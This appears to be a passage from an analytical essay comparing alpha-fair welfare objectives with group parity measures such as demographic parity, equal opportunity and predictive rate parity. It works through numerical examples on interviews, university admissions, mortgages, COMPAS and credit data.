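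The ex ante planner can give the first claimant nearly all of the good, because the second claimant's expected value is about 10,000 and a tiny share is enough. But in 99% of cases, the second claimant ends up with almost nothing.

Dütting and colleagues attribute the dividing line at alpha = 1 to the lowest utility, which limits M once alpha is above 1. A planner who serves some people well and others badly still gets a reasonable score when alpha is below 1, but above 1 a mistake about one person spoils the overall score.

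### What dividing the good leaves out

The model lets the planner give anyone a fraction of the good, but most selections are yes-or-no decisions. This matters little ex ante, because the planner can use each person's share as their probability of being selected. In the example with values of 1 and 2, giving the whole good to the first claimant with probability 2/3, and otherwise to the second, produces the same expected utilities as giving the first claimant 2/3 of the good and the second 1/3.

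Ex post, the difference is large because whoever loses that lottery has a utility of 0. With an indivisible good and no baselines, counting only gains leads to the same problem as before. M is zero for every choice when alpha is 1 or more, and the utilitarian policy is best at every alpha below 1.

The ex ante guarantee of one half also holds when positive baselines are added. The planner can give each person at least half of the expected gain the prophet would give, and adding the same positive baseline to both amounts keeps the planner's total at least half of the prophet's. The ex post guarantees don't carry over as easily, because their proofs rely on the formula for dividing the good.

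The assumption that values are independent is another limit. After an earthquake, one village's need is strong evidence about the next village's, so a planner could learn from the early requests.

### Selecting from the same people repeatedly

If a selection happens many times, a decision maker can take turns. Suppose Ann and Bob are identical again, each with a baseline of 1, and one of them gets a place in each of two rounds. Each place adds 3. Taking turns gives each of them a utility of 4. Tossing a coin in each round gives each an expected utility of 4, so the two policies are equal under the ex ante objective. But with coin tosses, the same person wins twice half the time, and the utilities are then 7 and 1. At alpha = 1, the average of M is 4 with turns and 3.32 with tosses.

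Taking turns requires remembering who won the first round. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that software that learns to make a series of decisions generally faces the same difficulty. When a welfare function gives most weight to the lowest utilities, the best choice depends on what each person has already received, so the paper adds each person's running total to the software's inputs. It also argues that fair treatment requires the ex ante objective, but that seems too strong. If people go through the process only once, equal averages over imagined repetitions don't help someone who loses every round.

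Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study a central platform that serves many participants over time with limited resources, such as a taxi company assigning trips to drivers. They maximize the platform's expected reward plus a weighted measure of welfare, which can be M at any alpha. The objective is ex ante because they apply the measure to the participants' expected rewards over time.

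Their main theorem covers participants who are identical except for their names. Any policy that ignores names and maximizes the platform's reward plus the weighted average of the participants' rewards is then also optimal for the fair objective. For example, if one driver expects to earn 10 under a policy and another expects 2, assigning the two roles at random lets both expect 6 without changing the platform's reward or the average. M is at least as high as before. Fairness therefore doesn't reduce the platform's reward plus the average, and alpha makes no difference to the best policy.

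The random assignment is essential. Tu and colleagues simulated 10 to 60 taxis in midtown Manhattan, using the same plan for how many taxis should do each task, and compared assigning the tasks at random with always starting with the same taxis. Average earnings were similar, but always starting with the same taxis did clearly worse on a measure that gives the lowest earners the most weight. With random assignment and 10 taxis, average earnings were 72.18 and M at alpha = 1 was 72.16, so almost no inequality remained.

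In a larger simulation, a rule that always gave the next trip to the driver who had earned least scored well below the method that Tu and colleagues developed. On the combined objective, it scored 260 against 421 with 60 taxis, and 318 against 602 with 300. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving priority to low earners, because the rule also fixed fares at 5.1 times the base fare. The other method could adjust its fares, and its average multiplier was 3.04 with 60 taxis and 1.38 with 300.

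The theorem applies to identical participants, the case where alpha-fairness matters least. Candidates for a loan or a transplant differ in their baselines and benefits, so swapping their roles at random would change the total. Tu and colleagues leave participants of different types for future work. Even among identical drivers, the theorem equalizes only expected outcomes, and a driver who has had a run of bad trips gets no priority for a better one unless the policy tracks past earnings.

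## What alpha fairness implies for parity between groups

An alpha-fair rule scores candidates one at a time and ignores group membership. Its selections still give each group a selection rate, which can be compared across groups. Chen and colleagues ask when the alpha-fair selection also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive rate parity.

Parity of selection rates and parity of welfare coincide only under special conditions, some of which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives. For example, equal selection rates among the unqualified give them equal expected utility if the utility of selection is the same in both groups and so is the utility of rejection. Chen and colleagues focus on groups that start from different positions, where that condition fails.

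### A model with two groups

One of the two groups is protected, meaning it is disadvantaged in its qualifications. Everyone in the protected group has the baseline b, and everyone in the other group has a higher baseline, B. Within each group, the model spreads selection benefits evenly between a highest and a lowest value. If benefits in a group run from 1.5 down to 0.5, the person 60% of the way down the list has a benefit of 0.9.

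Everyone in a group has the same baseline, so within each group a larger benefit means a larger welfare gain. When the two groups are combined and ranked by welfare gain, each group's members therefore stay in order of benefit, and people are selected from the top until the places run out.

Write S for the selection rate in the other group, s for the rate in the protected group, and β for the protected group's share of all candidates. The overall selection rate σ fixes the trade-off between them:

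(1 − β)S + βs = σ

By Theorem 2, when the process stops, both groups usually have some places, and the last person chosen from each group has the same welfare gain. If the gains differed, moving a place from the group with the smaller gain to the group with the larger one would raise W. With a finite number of people the two gains differ slightly, but the difference vanishes as the groups grow. Sometimes one group's gains are larger at every possible division. That group then gets places until all its members have been chosen, and the other group gets any that remain.

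Chen and colleagues try the model on three scenarios, named here after the examples they give:

| Scenario | Benefits, protected group | Benefits, other group | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Protected candidates are less likely to get the job because their qualifications are less obvious |
| University | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Some talented but poor applicants would gain more than anybody else |
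| Mortgages | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Many protected borrowers could lose their homes |

Each scenario is run with places for 25%, 60% and 80% of the candidates. Overall, 60% of candidates are qualified, so there are fewer places than qualified candidates at the first rate, equally many at the second, and more at the third. In the protected group 50% are qualified, against 65% in the other group, which implies that a third of the candidates are protected, since 0.65 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.6.

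### One case worked through

Take interviews for 60% of the candidates. Demographic parity requires a rate of 60% in both groups. The last person chosen from the other group then has a benefit of 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.9, and the last from the protected group has 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. An alpha-fair selection has demographic parity only if these two people have the same welfare gain, which is what Theorem 3 says in general. (The cases where one group takes priority throughout can't give parity, because one group then gets either everything or nothing.)

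At alpha = 0 the gains are 0.9 and 0.52, so parity gives the protected group too many places. Raising alpha puts more weight on the group with the lower baseline until the gains are equal. Chen and colleagues report that this happens at alpha = 0.833.

The paper doesn't give the baselines, so its result of 0.833 is hard to check directly. Baselines of 1 and 0.5 give 0.840, but they can't be right for the mortgage scenario because a borrower with a benefit of −0.5 would have a utility of zero, and the model requires every utility to be positive. Baselines of 1.2 and 0.6 meet that condition and give 0.835. Other pairs fit too, but if b is above 0.5, as the mortgage scenario requires, the published result implies that B is between about 1.9 and 2 times b.

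So the other group starts out roughly twice as well off. Since baselines don't matter at alpha = 0 and only their ratio matters at alpha = 1, a ratio of 2 is enough to calculate the selection rates at both values:

| Overall rate | alpha | Interviews: other / protected | University: other / protected | Mortgages: other / protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 37.5% / 0% | 21% / 33% | 32% / 11% |
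| 25% | 1 | 17% / 42% | 0% / 75% | 19% / 37% |
| 60% | 0 | 75% / 31% | 65% / 49% | 77% / 26% |
| 60% | 1 | 57% / 67% | 48% / 84% | 68% / 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 93% / 54% | 91% / 59% | 100% / 40% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% / 81% | 75% / 89% | 95% / 49% |

### Demographic parity is often a modest demand

The paper's main finding is that proportional fairness (alpha = 1) gives the protected group a higher selection rate than the other group in seven of the nine cases. By this standard, demographic parity usually does less for a disadvantaged group than proportional fairness, a common engineering benchmark, although people often present parity as a strong intervention on the group's behalf.

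The difference between the groups' selection rates varies a lot. In the university scenario, with places for 25% of candidates, proportional fairness gives every place to the protected group. In the interview scenario, with places for 80%, the groups' rates are 80% and 81%, which is practically parity.

The following table gives the alpha that produces demographic parity. It uses baselines of 1.2 and 0.6, so the figures may differ a little from those behind the paper's plots:

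| Overall rate | Interviews | University | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.73 | None | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.68 | None |

Parity requires a larger alpha as the number of places grows, because the additional protected candidates benefit less and less from selection. The two empty cells have opposite causes. In the university scenario at 25%, the protected group is already ahead at alpha = 0, because its most talented members benefit more from selection than anyone else, and raising alpha only widens its lead. The same happens whenever there are places for fewer than 40% of the candidates, whatever the baselines.

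If 80% of people overall get mortgages, parity requires lending to 80% of the protected group, but only two thirds of its members would benefit. The last borrower chosen would have a benefit of −0.2, and no alpha gives a harmful loan priority over a beneficial one. As the overall share rises toward two thirds, the alpha needed for parity grows without limit. With fewer loans, the scenario behaves like the others. At 25%, parity means lending to the top quarter of each group, where nobody is at risk, so an alpha of 0.56 is enough.

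Parity needs a smaller alpha in the university scenario than in the interview scenario, even though rejection harms some protected applicants more in the university scenario. Greater harm from rejection is equivalent to a larger benefit from selection, and even the utilitarian objective counts benefits in full, so alpha has less left to correct. In *Tepper School Study Offers a Better Way to Make AI Fairer*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the research, Davis motivates it with a similar case, a refused mortgage that hurts a disadvantaged applicant more.

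Exact parity is also a stricter test than most people apply. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats unfairness as a matter of degree, measured for example by the gap between two selection rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law that counts a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. In the interview scenario with places for 60%, each group's rate is at least four fifths of the other's for any alpha from about 0.62 to 1.06. That range includes proportional fairness, which would therefore pass the rule. With places for 25%, it would fail badly, because the other group's rate would be 40% of the protected group's.

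Equal rates don't mean equal gains either. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) calls it well known that equal selection rates, overall or among the qualified, can widen the gap between groups. (That paper also uses the term "α-fairness", but for a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores, so a smaller α there is stricter.)

In the interview scenario, demographic parity with 60% of the candidates selected gives the other group an average gain of 0.72 per member and the protected group 0.46, so the gap between their average utilities grows from 0.6 to 0.86. Proportional fairness also widens the gap, to 0.80. It stays at 0.6 only when alpha is about 1.6, where about 90% of the protected group and 45% of the other group get interviews. A prioritarian wouldn't object to the wider gap as such, but would ask whether the protected group's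 average gain of 0.46 could have been higher.

### Equal opportunity and predictive rate parity

To account for qualifications, Chen and colleagues assume that qualified people benefit more than unqualified people in the same group. The qualified are therefore the top 65% of one list and the top 50% of the other, and all of them are selected before anyone unqualified.

The share of qualified people who get a place is therefore S/0.65 in the other group and s/0.5 in the protected group, or 1 if a group has more places than qualified members. Equal opportunity holds if these shares match. By Theorem 4, they match only if both groups' selection rates are the same fraction of their qualification rates, or if both groups have places for all their qualified members. Predictive rate parity compares the share of selected people who are qualified. This share is 1 until a group runs out of qualified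 people, and then falls to 0.65/S or 0.5/s. By Theorem 5, the shares match if neither group's selections exceed its qualified members, or if both exceed them in the same proportion.

What these measures require depends on how many places there are.

When there are places for only 25% of people, fewer than are qualified, equal opportunity selects 27% of the other group and 21% of the protected group. The protected group's rate is then 77% of the other group's, just below the four-fifths line. Because equal opportunity accepts a lower rate for the protected group, it requires a smaller alpha than demographic parity, about 0.65 instead of 0.73 for interviews and 0.41 instead of 0.56 for mortgages. In the university scenario, the protected group is ahead on equal opportunity too, even at alpha = 0.

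Predictive rate parity is easy to meet here because almost everyone selected is qualified. Chen and colleagues conclude that it has little value when many qualified people are rejected. That is right when alpha is moderate, but in the university scenario proportional fairness selects 75% of a group in which 50% are qualified, so a third of those selected are unqualified. A high alpha therefore does affect the measure, but only by making parity harder to meet.

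Suppose 60% of candidates are qualified and 60% are selected overall. If the same fraction of qualified people were selected from both groups and that fraction were below 1, some places would be left over. If unqualified people were selected from one group, some qualified people in the other would have to be left out. Equal opportunity therefore requires selecting every qualified person and nobody else, as does predictive rate parity. Because both measures require only perfect accuracy here, Chen and colleagues consider neither suitable as a fairness criterion in this case.

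This argument depends on selecting qualified people before unqualified ones, which nobody can do reliably in practice. Suppose 100 protected candidates, 50 of them qualified, compete for 180 places with 200 candidates from the other group, 130 of them qualified. The selector makes mistakes, and only 144 places go to qualified people. If 104 of those people are from the other group and 40 are protected, 80% of each group's qualified members get a place. If the split is 117 and 27, the figures are 90% and 54%. The selector is equally accurate overall in both cases, but only the first satisfies equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is therefore still useful for checking how mistakes affect each group, even when there are as many places as qualified people. In the model, it gives no reason to depart from an accurate selection.

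When there are places for 80% of people, which is more than the number qualified, equal opportunity holds at every alpha in the interview and university scenarios because all the qualified people get places. Predictive rate parity becomes meaningful here, since some of the people selected are unqualified. In the interview scenario at alpha = 0, 70% of those selected from the other group are qualified, compared with 93% of those from the protected group. Both figures are 75% when alpha is about 0.5. At alpha = 1, they are 82% for the other group and 62% for the protected group.

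Selectors seldom want to admit more people than are qualified, but Chen and colleagues suggest parole as a possible exception. If released prisoners from a protected group reoffend less often than others, the parole board may have held them to a stricter standard. A fairer board would release more prisoners from the group, as a larger alpha would require, and this would lower the group's predictive rate. In the mortgage scenario, predictive rate parity at 80% would require lending to two thirds of the protected group. No finite alpha achieves this parity, because the last of those borrowers would gain nothing.

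### How much depends on the gap in baselines

The finding about proportional fairness rests on the two-to-one ratio of baselines. Since alpha = 1 goes by percentage gains, the protected group gets the higher rate if, at equal rates, its last selected member has the larger one. That gives a minimum for the ratio B/b, which follows from the published benefit ranges alone:

| Overall rate | Interviews | University | Mortgages |
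|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.56 | Any | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.73 | 1.19 | 7 |
| 80% | 1.94 | 1.56 | Impossible |

If the other group were only 1.5 times as well off, proportional fairness would leave the protected group below parity in the interview scenario at all three rates. The "usually" in the paper's conclusion therefore depends on the protected group starting with about half the other group's utility. Shifting the utility scale would also change this ratio.

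The results also depend on the assumption that benefits are spread evenly. Chen and colleagues say that an uneven spread would be more realistic but would give basically the same qualitative results. Alpha would still work in the same direction, but the particular values would change. Suppose the protected group's benefits in the interview scenario still ran from 1 to 0.2 but bunched towards the bottom, so that the person 60% of the way down the list gained 0.33 instead of 0.52. Demographic parity at 60% would then require an alpha of about 1.3 instead of 0.83, and proportional fairness would give the protected group less than parity.

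In all three scenarios the protected group benefits less on average: 0.6 against 1.0 for interviews, 0.6 against 0.65 for university places, and 0.25 against 0.75 for mortgages. There is some evidence that the reverse is common. Sharma and Wilder analysed five randomized trials, and in most of them people with worse predicted outcomes tended to gain more from the help, although in the job-training trial the gain was flat across people. The estimates are noisy, little of the pattern is statistically significant, and the trials compare individuals, not protected groups. But if worse-off groups do tend to gain more, demographic parity would give them fewer places than even the utilitarian selection, which would strengthen the case that parity is a modest demand.

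### What happens inside a group

The results for equal opportunity and predictive rate parity depend on the assumption that everybody in a group has the same baseline, which makes ordering people by benefit the same as ordering them by welfare gain. But real groups contain richer and poorer people. Suppose one protected candidate has a baseline of 0.6 and a benefit of 0.5, and another has a baseline of 1 and a benefit of 0.7. At alpha = 1 their welfare gains are 0.61 and 0.53, so the one with the smaller benefit comes first. If only the second candidate is qualified, the rule ranks an unqualified person above a qualified one in the same group, and the results no longer hold.

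Chen and colleagues defend the ordering by saying that neither utility nor fairness gives an apparent reason for any other order within a group. But differences in baselines do give a reason, the same one that favours the protected group over the other group.

Using a group average as everyone's baseline would also misdirect priority. At alpha = 1, a protected candidate with a baseline of 1.2 and a benefit of 0.5 has a welfare gain of 0.35. Using her group's average baseline of 0.6 instead raises her calculated gain to 0.61, and she may then be selected over someone from the other group who is much worse off than she is.

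### Who counts as qualified

The assumption that qualified people benefit more is plausible for loans, since a borrower who defaults may end up worse off. It is less plausible for jobs and university places. An applicant with an 80% chance of getting a job that would add 0.5 to her utility has an expected benefit of 0.4 from an interview. An applicant with a 50% chance of getting a job that would add 2 has an expected benefit of 1. The stronger applicant may well gain less because she has other offers. If their baselines are equal, every alpha-fair rule, including the utilitarian one, puts the weaker applicant first.

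The qualification rates also fit the benefit ranges a little poorly. In the interview scenario, the qualified candidates are the top 50% of the protected group, with benefits of 0.6 or more, and the top 65% of the other group, with benefits of 0.85 or more. So a protected candidate with a benefit of 0.65 is qualified and someone from the other group with 0.8 is not, even though the scenario explains lower benefits by a lower chance of getting the job. If a single cutoff applied to both groups and 60% of all candidates were above it, 75% of the other group and 31% of the protected group would be qualified. With places for 60% of candidates, equal opportunity would then select the same people as the utilitarian criterion (alpha = 0).

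A more basic worry is who decides what "qualified" means. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) reports Kasy and Abebe's point that fairness among people of equal "merit", as the decision maker's objective defines it, can reinforce existing inequalities. A bank that counts people as qualified if they repay will find fewer of them in a group with lower incomes, and equal opportunity then requires a lower selection rate in that group. The alpha-fair objective doesn't use the bank's definition, but it does use the benefits of selection, which will be smaller wherever poverty makes repayment less likely.

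### The selector's own interests

The model leaves out what the selector gains, such as a bank's profits. If the selector gains most from the same people who benefit most, this omission has little effect on the order within each group, but it may still affect how many places each group gets.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) models the utility of both the selector and the people affected by its decisions. One example uses a German dataset of loan applicants, takes the lender's expected profit as its utility, and compares lending policies by how well off they leave borrowers in different groups. A lender that could set a separate policy for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum profit while raising the average utility of the worst-off group, but less than 75% if it aimed to equalize average utility across groups. How much a selector gives up therefore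 depends heavily on the kind of fairness it pursues. An alpha-fair objective is closer in spirit to the first aim, because it gives no credit for levelling down. However, these results compare group averages and use utilities that the researchers assigned, so they are little guide to what a given alpha would cost a real bank.

A selector's interests can also change who gets chosen within a group if somebody imposes parity as a rule. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 1 on a default. One group has 50 applicants, each with a 60% chance of repaying. Another has five with a 90% chance and five with 60%. The lender would like to lend to everyone, but predictive rate parity forbids this, because on average 60% of the first group's borrowers would repay and 75% of the second's. The first group's rate can't go up, so to lend to both groups, the lender has to bring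 the second group's rate down to 60% by refusing its five best applicants. It would do so, because the remaining 55 loans earn 11 on average, whereas lending only to the second group would earn 5. An alpha-fair selection never passes over better applicants for worse ones when their baselines are equal.

### More than two groups

Most real populations contain several groups that might need protection, and some of their interests conflict. In a position paper in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), Hooker, a co-author of the two-group model, says that a suitable alpha can yield a desired degree of parity across several groups at once. The position paper cites the two-group paper as having shown this, but the two-group paper models only two groups and lists parity across all groups as a question for further research.

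A single alpha generally can't produce exact parity across three groups. Suppose the other group has the interview benefits, from 0.5 to 1.5, and two protected groups share the same low baseline, one with benefits from 0.2 to 1 and the other with benefits from −0.5 to 1. With places for 60% of everybody, the first protected group reaches parity with the other group at an alpha of about 0.83, and the second only at about 2.5. At any alpha in between, the first is above parity with the other group and the second is below it. This result is optimal under the alpha-fair objective because members of the second group further down the list would gain less from a place, and some would be worse off with one.

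## A welfare objective compared with parity constraints

On its own, a parity measure only tests an existing selection. To produce a selection, researchers usually maximise the selector's expected gain, subject to the groups being equal on the chosen measure. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) describes this as the standard approach. The calculation does not include what the candidates gain or lose.

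### A separate cut-off for each group

Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The expected profit on an applicant with repayment probability p is 5p − 4, so a lender with no fairness constraint lends to every applicant with p above 80%. Two groups have 100 applicants each, with repayment probabilities spread evenly from 50% to 100% in the first and from 40% to 90% in the second. The lender makes 40 loans to the first group and 20 to the second, and expects a profit of 25.

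Demographic parity here requires the same number of loans to each group. The most profitable way to comply is to make 30 to each, with cut-offs of 85% for the first group and 75% for the second. Profit falls to 22.5 because the lender refuses ten profitable applicants and accepts ten on whom it expects a small loss. Equal opportunity gives almost the same cut-offs in this example.

The lender would act the same way if somebody paid it 0.25 for each loan to the second group and charged it 0.25 for each loan to the first. The payment is the same for every member of a group, so a comfortable applicant from the second group gets as much help as a destitute one, and a destitute applicant from the first group is at a disadvantage. An alpha-fair objective would instead weight each applicant by that person's own baseline.

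Baumann and colleagues credit earlier work with proving that a separate cut-off for each group is optimal under demographic parity and equal opportunity. They prove that separate cut-offs are also optimal under predictive rate parity, but the best cut-off for one group can then be an upper limit, so that the selector takes the people in that group least likely to succeed. The lender in the last section followed such a rule when it refused its five best applicants.

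### When the measures disagree

The best-known dispute over parity measures concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and whose scores American judges use when deciding whether to release people. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the program disadvantaged Black defendants, because among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test and that each label, high-risk or low-risk, was about equally reliable for both groups.

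Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that in each of two groups the program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and that 75% of the people it flags do reoffend. Each group has 100 defendants, of whom 50 will reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
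| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both. Closing that gap would require making the label less reliable for one group or labeling a different share of its reoffenders high-risk. Baumann and colleagues note that the main families of parity measures can hold at the same time only in highly constrained cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of reoffending.

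*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* gives this lack of agreement as one reason to seek an alternative to parity measures. It argues that statisticians developed the measures to assess predictions, not to determine what is fair. The measures also require someone to choose which groups to protect, and there is no clear principle for choosing them other than following the law.

Under a welfare objective, the decision would depend on how much detention harms a person who would not have reoffended and how much a crime harms its victim. Those seem to be the right considerations, but the model of selection used so far can't account for both, because it counts only the candidates' utilities, and victims are not candidates. The objective would also have to include the victims, with an estimate of how badly off they would be.

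### Parity that helps nobody

Parity measures also leave out how a decision affects people. *Fairness vs Performance* gives the example of a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms everyone else through its side effects. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease, treating 30% of each group satisfies demographic parity but harms at least two thirds of those treated in the second group.

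A selector can also reach parity by selecting fewer people from one group without selecting more from the other. For example, the same lender might have 100 applicants in each group, with 40 in the first and 20 in the second who have a 90% chance of repaying. Everyone else has a 30% chance. A loan to an applicant with a 90% chance brings an expected profit of 0.5, and a loan to anyone else brings an expected loss of 2.5. Under demographic parity, the lender's best policy is to make 20 loans to each group. Twenty applicants in the first group who would probably repay lose the loans they would otherwise get, and nobody in the second group gains one.

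*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* shows that demographic parity can be written as a social welfare function, equal to 1 minus the gap between the two selection rates. This function reaches its maximum even when nobody is selected.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2020) examines how often stricter parity has this kind of effect when software learns from past cases. The software is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between favourable and unfavourable cases. A constraint limits the association between people's group and their distance from the boundary, and a tolerance sets how strict the limit is. Hu and Chen measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable decision.

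As the tolerance shrinks, the boundary moves. Over some ranges the system scores as fairer even though every applicant gets the same result as before. Then one person crosses the boundary. Hu and Chen derive the conditions under which that person goes from approval to refusal and nobody goes the other way. One group is then worse off, the other is no better off, and the classifier fits the data less well. A decision maker who always prefers the stricter setting will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which rules out choosing an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

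Hu and Chen tested this on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and treated the prediction as a credit decision. Tightening the constraint generally raised the share of women approved and lowered the share of men. But the changes weren't steady, and at some points a stricter constraint left both groups with fewer approvals. They suggest that somebody who cares about welfare might prefer a tolerance of about 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

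This is evidence against always preferring the stricter setting, but not against parity constraints in general, since the constraint mostly helped the group it was meant to help in this dataset. The constraint is also only a proxy for parity, so a smaller tolerance doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in approval rates. If a selector must fill exactly m places, the two groups can't both lose places, so the result matters most for decisions with no fixed number of places, such as credit scoring.

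An alpha-fair objective never prefers an outcome that is worse for some candidates and better for none, because W rises whenever anybody's utility rises.

### The mortgage example

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* tests whether a welfare objective also narrows the gaps between groups. It uses the German credit dataset, which labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. Of the 548 people under 35, 65% are good risks, compared with 76% of the 452 older people. Chen and Hooker trained an ordinary prediction model on 800 people, tested it on the other 200, and repeated this with five random splits:

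| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70.33% | 82.14% |
| Good risks approved | 82.03% | 91.01% |
| Bad risks refused | 51.05% | 45.27% |

The model therefore violates both demographic parity and equal opportunity. It wrongly approves older people more often than younger people and wrongly rejects them less often. The gap in approval rates is about 12 points, close to the 11-point gap in the labels.

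They then added a welfare objective in two ways. In the first, the model predicts each applicant's chance of repaying, and a second step divides a budget of 5,000 among the 200 applicants. Each applicant requests a random amount of up to 100, so the budget covers about half of the total requested. The utilitarian objective funds the applicants most likely to repay, which gives the older group a larger share of what it asked for. Proportional fairness (alpha = 1) makes the two groups' shares more equal but lowers the overall total.

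The second way is to build the welfare objective into the model's training. When welfare had a small weight, proportional fairness and maximin narrowed the gaps in approvals and in equal opportunity, while the utilitarian objective and alpha = 0.5 had little effect. With a larger weight, all four objectives narrowed the gaps, and the model's accuracy fell only slightly.

Neither method required anyone to specify which group to protect, which is the strongest point in favour of a welfare objective here. But the first result follows almost automatically from how the example defines utility. At alpha = 1, the probability of repayment has no effect on the loans, and the gap narrows because the rule stops using the predictions that created it. A bank that ignored its predictions would get a similar result without any welfare objective. The utilities in the second method mostly reward correct decisions.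 The example shows that the approach can work in software, but it's weak evidence that welfare objectives generally bring parity. In the two-group model of the last section, parity needed a different alpha in each scenario, and sometimes no alpha was enough.

### Equal standing

Suppose five men and five women, all with identical baselines and benefits, apply for five places. Every way of filling the places gives the same W. An employer who picks the five men because they are men has made an optimal selection under the alpha-fair objective, and could do the same every year.

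The alpha fairness objective does not depend on whether the people who lose out all belong to one group. This is because swapping two people's utilities never makes an outcome better or worse, a condition that helps to justify the formula. An outcome in which everyone who loses out belongs to one group would violate demographic parity.

A defender of welfare objectives can reply that discrimination does harm beyond the loss of the job, because it can humiliate people and lead others to expect less of the whole group. If the utilities included those harms, the five men would no longer be an optimal choice. But somebody would have to measure the harms, and many people think that hiring only men would be wrong even if no woman ever found out. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is for people to relate to one another as equals, rather than to give each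 person the right amount of something. On that view, a parity measure is useful as evidence of how an institution treats a group, even though equal rates are not valuable in themselves.

Hu and Chen criticize parity constraints but accept part of this. They write that a gap between groups is sometimes objectionable in itself, and that reducing it can then matter more than raising the disadvantaged group's utility. They object when people impose a constraint without giving any such reason.

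Derek Leben, the philosopher who wrote the two-group paper with Chen and Hooker, draws on Rawls in his book *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* (2025). Equal opportunity is a natural starting point for a Rawlsian because Rawls gave priority to fair opportunity for jobs and offices. The two-group paper gives less support to equal opportunity as a statistical measure. The two positions are compatible if fair opportunity means a real chance to become qualified and to compete, which the statistical measure does not capture.

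A selector can also combine the two approaches by ranking candidates by an alpha-fair score and then checking selection rates, with a random draw to break ties. In the example of the ten applicants, the draw would remove the discrimination without lowering W.

### What an outsider can check

To check demographic parity, a regulator needs a list of who applied, which group each person belongs to and who got a place. Equal opportunity is harder to check, as the first section explained. An alpha-fair rule is harder still, because the regulator would need a baseline and a benefit for every candidate.

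An outsider's ability to check a criterion matters most when the selector has a reason to cheat. The journalists in the COMPAS case could calculate error rates from public records without Northpointe's cooperation. If a bank said it followed an alpha-fair rule, an outsider couldn't test the claim without the bank's estimates of how much each applicant would gain, and the bank could adjust those estimates to justify the loans it wanted to make.

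A selector can also abuse parity by filling a group's quota with poorly chosen candidates, which still satisfies the constraint. Parity requires data on group membership, which some selectors don't collect or can't legally use. An alpha-fair rule needs no group data if its baselines come from facts about each individual.

### Has the arbitrariness only moved?

An alpha-fair rule requires a choice of alpha, much as parity measures require a choice between incompatible standards, which critics call arbitrary. Layard and Oparina associate alpha = 0 with Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer and an infinite alpha with Rawls, so philosophers have held views at both ends of the range. Chen and Hooker concede that alpha has no apparent interpretation apart from its role in the formula. The methods for choosing it from acceptable losses, past decisions or surveys all leave a wide range of answers. A selector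 must also choose a utility scale and its zero, so an alpha-fair rule may require more judgments than a parity measure.

Alpha fairness still has the advantage that people can argue about it in terms of specific candidates. If two people disagree about whether alpha should be 1 or 2, they can look at which candidates each value selects and debate whether D's small gain should outweigh B's large one. Choosing between equal opportunity and predictive rate parity means comparing ratios, and it's much less clear what either ratio means for any particular person.

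A selector who refuses to state judgments about welfare still makes them. In an earlier version of their paper, Hu and Chen (2019) prove that any classifier's decisions maximise a weighted sum of individuals' utilities for some choice of weights. Economists could then ask whether those weights are defensible.

The result is less informative for goods that come in whole units. The proof weights each person in inverse proportion to their gain, which makes all weighted gains equal. The actual decisions are then optimal, but so is every other selection of the same size. Comparing pairs of candidates is more informative. Giving a place to D, whose benefit is 0.5, instead of A, whose benefit is 8, implies valuing a unit of gain to D at least 16 times as much as a unit to A, while choosing A over D implies valuing it at most 16 times as much.

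### Legal problems

Using a separate cut-off for each group means treating people differently because of their group, which the law often forbids. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Gupta and colleagues find that group-specific rules give better trade-offs between fairness and the selector's benefit than a single rule, but they note the legal and ethical concerns about differential treatment.

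An alpha-fair rule has the same problem if the selector infers baselines from group membership. In the two-group model, everyone in a group has the same baseline, so applying it directly would give a candidate priority because of her group. The selector could avoid this by measuring each person's circumstances, such as income or savings.

But individual data may not settle the matter. *Fairness vs Performance* points out that software can often infer a person's group from correlated features. In one of its examples, an algorithm without access to the protected attribute still produces different cut-offs for the two groups. A court might ask whether a baseline built from a person's address and occupation measures need or is just a proxy for race.

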